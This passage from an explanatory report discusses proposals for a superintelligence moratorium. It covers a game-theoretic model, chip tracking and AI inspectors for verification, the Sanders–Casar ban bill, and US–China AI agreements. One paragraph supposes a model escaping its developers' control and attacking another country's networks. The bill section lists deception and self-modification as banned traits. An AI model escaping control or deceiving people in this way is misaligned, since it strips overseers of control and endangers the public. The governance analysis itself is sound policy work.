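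The model is more favourable to a moratorium than it first appears, because it assumes that if both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence and wins, without any risk. The choice in the model is therefore between a hasty race and a slow, perfectly safe one. A real moratorium might last for decades without producing a safe method, or might leave some danger when it ended. Either possibility would make pausing less attractive than it is in the model.

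Roussel and colleagues list several other simplifications. There are only two states, each chooses only once, and both face the same known cost. The race ends with the first winner. The simplifications also leave out politicians with elections to win, whose interests may differ from their country's. Roussel and colleagues expect that more states would make a pause harder to keep. They also accept that a moratorium needs more than self-interest to work, and mention the lack of ways to verify one.

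They argue that leaders increasingly see the danger as high, which would make a pause more likely. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, polls showing that Americans are worried, and a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed that year. Much of this predates President Trump's return to office, and public worry does not always change what a government wants. In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Trump uses the word for all AI, but a leader who believes this sees the race as winner-takes-all, the situation in which pausing is hardest. In China, however, *Qiushi*'s November warning about human survival suggests that some people in Beijing may now see the danger as greater.

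### Checking that a rival has stopped

Inspectors could track chips much more easily than ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues describe chips that calculate their location from the time signals take to reach several known points. The result would be accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. Sealed cameras could confirm that registered chips were still in place. Chips could also be designed to need a regular electronic permit to keep working, or to connect only to chips in an approved group, which would make it harder to assemble a large cluster in secret.

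These tools are mainly meant to stop smugglers and terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the chip features to be perfect, and a superpower that designs its own chips could leave them out. They suggest that an AI inspector could check a data centre by reading the code and commands on the site and reporting only whether the operators were building a forbidden model. This would protect commercial and military secrets, but both governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the inspector.

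Military use makes verification harder still. Much of the work in the large data centres that the Pentagon wants would be classified. China is unlikely to accept an agreement that exempts these sites, and the Pentagon is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors examine them. The PLA's computers would pose the same problem. The two governments could count chips at military sites without looking at the work, but a count would not show whether a centre was planning supply routes or training a frontier model. Military demand for ordinary AI could therefore obstruct a ban on superintelligence even if no military wanted superintelligence.

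### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most far-reaching American proposal for a ban came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar on 23 September 2026. Their bill, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would forbid any "person or entity" to develop or deploy superintelligence. A new federal department would enforce the ban and oversee the destruction of any forbidden system. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose the right to exist.

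The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until the department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before building such a system and get approval before releasing it, Roll Call reports. The bill would ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, change their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

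The bill defines superintelligence very broadly. Its definition covers AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI, and AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. A court might well agree, since frontier models already equal or surpass skilled people at many kinds of intellectual work.

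The summary does not mention the Pentagon, so it is unclear whether a military laboratory would count as an "entity". This would matter greatly if armed forces wanted superintelligence as a weapon. The ban on models that help to design nuclear weapons could also affect the Department of Energy's work on the American arsenal. The new department would remove the ability to carry out "unauthorized" cyberattacks, a word that seems to allow attacks by the NSA.

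A national ban leaves other countries free to continue, and Casar acknowledged that some in the technology industry opposed a compulsory pause without an international agreement. The bill would make it American policy to seek such an agreement, with the help of allies and export controls. As in the worked example, a country that stopped without one would be relying on its rival to stop too. Supporters can reply that stopping the leading companies, which are American, would slow the whole field because Chinese developers learn so much from American models.

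Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave the bill little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. It has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump opposes such controls and could veto the bill. *Reason* reported that Casar's priority for the new Congress is a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. This ban would target the automated research that Hendrycks and colleagues fear most, and would restrict less of today's AI than the Sanders bill.

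### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have accepted one explicit limit on military AI. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed for the first time that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement shows that rival military powers can publicly rule out a use of AI even while competing more widely.

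Biden and Xi gave up little by agreeing to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, since neither was known to want a machine that could launch them by itself. Their statement is not a treaty, and it includes no inspections or penalties. It does not define human control, so a president who had three minutes to approve an AI's recommendation might still count as being in control. The statement does not restrict AI that detects incoming missiles, finds a rival's submarines or breaks into its command networks, any of which could make a nuclear war more likely. It also does not cover conventional weapons or include Russia, and it does not limit how capable an AI either country may build.

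At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi discussed AI more broadly and agreed to hold a regular dialogue on it and set up a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

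Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China would share ways to test advanced models before release and to keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither country has promised to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

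The incident channel could prevent some of the misunderstandings that would make sabotage dangerous. If a Chinese model escaped its developers' control and attacked American networks, Beijing could warn Washington and explain that it had not ordered the attack. But the two governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. A government might also hesitate to report an incident that revealed how advanced its models were.

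Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into what it meant. Bessent afterwards described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, which would extend the idea behind the 2024 statement beyond nuclear weapons. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, had called in September for an agreement on basic inspections, but neither government has announced one. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China.
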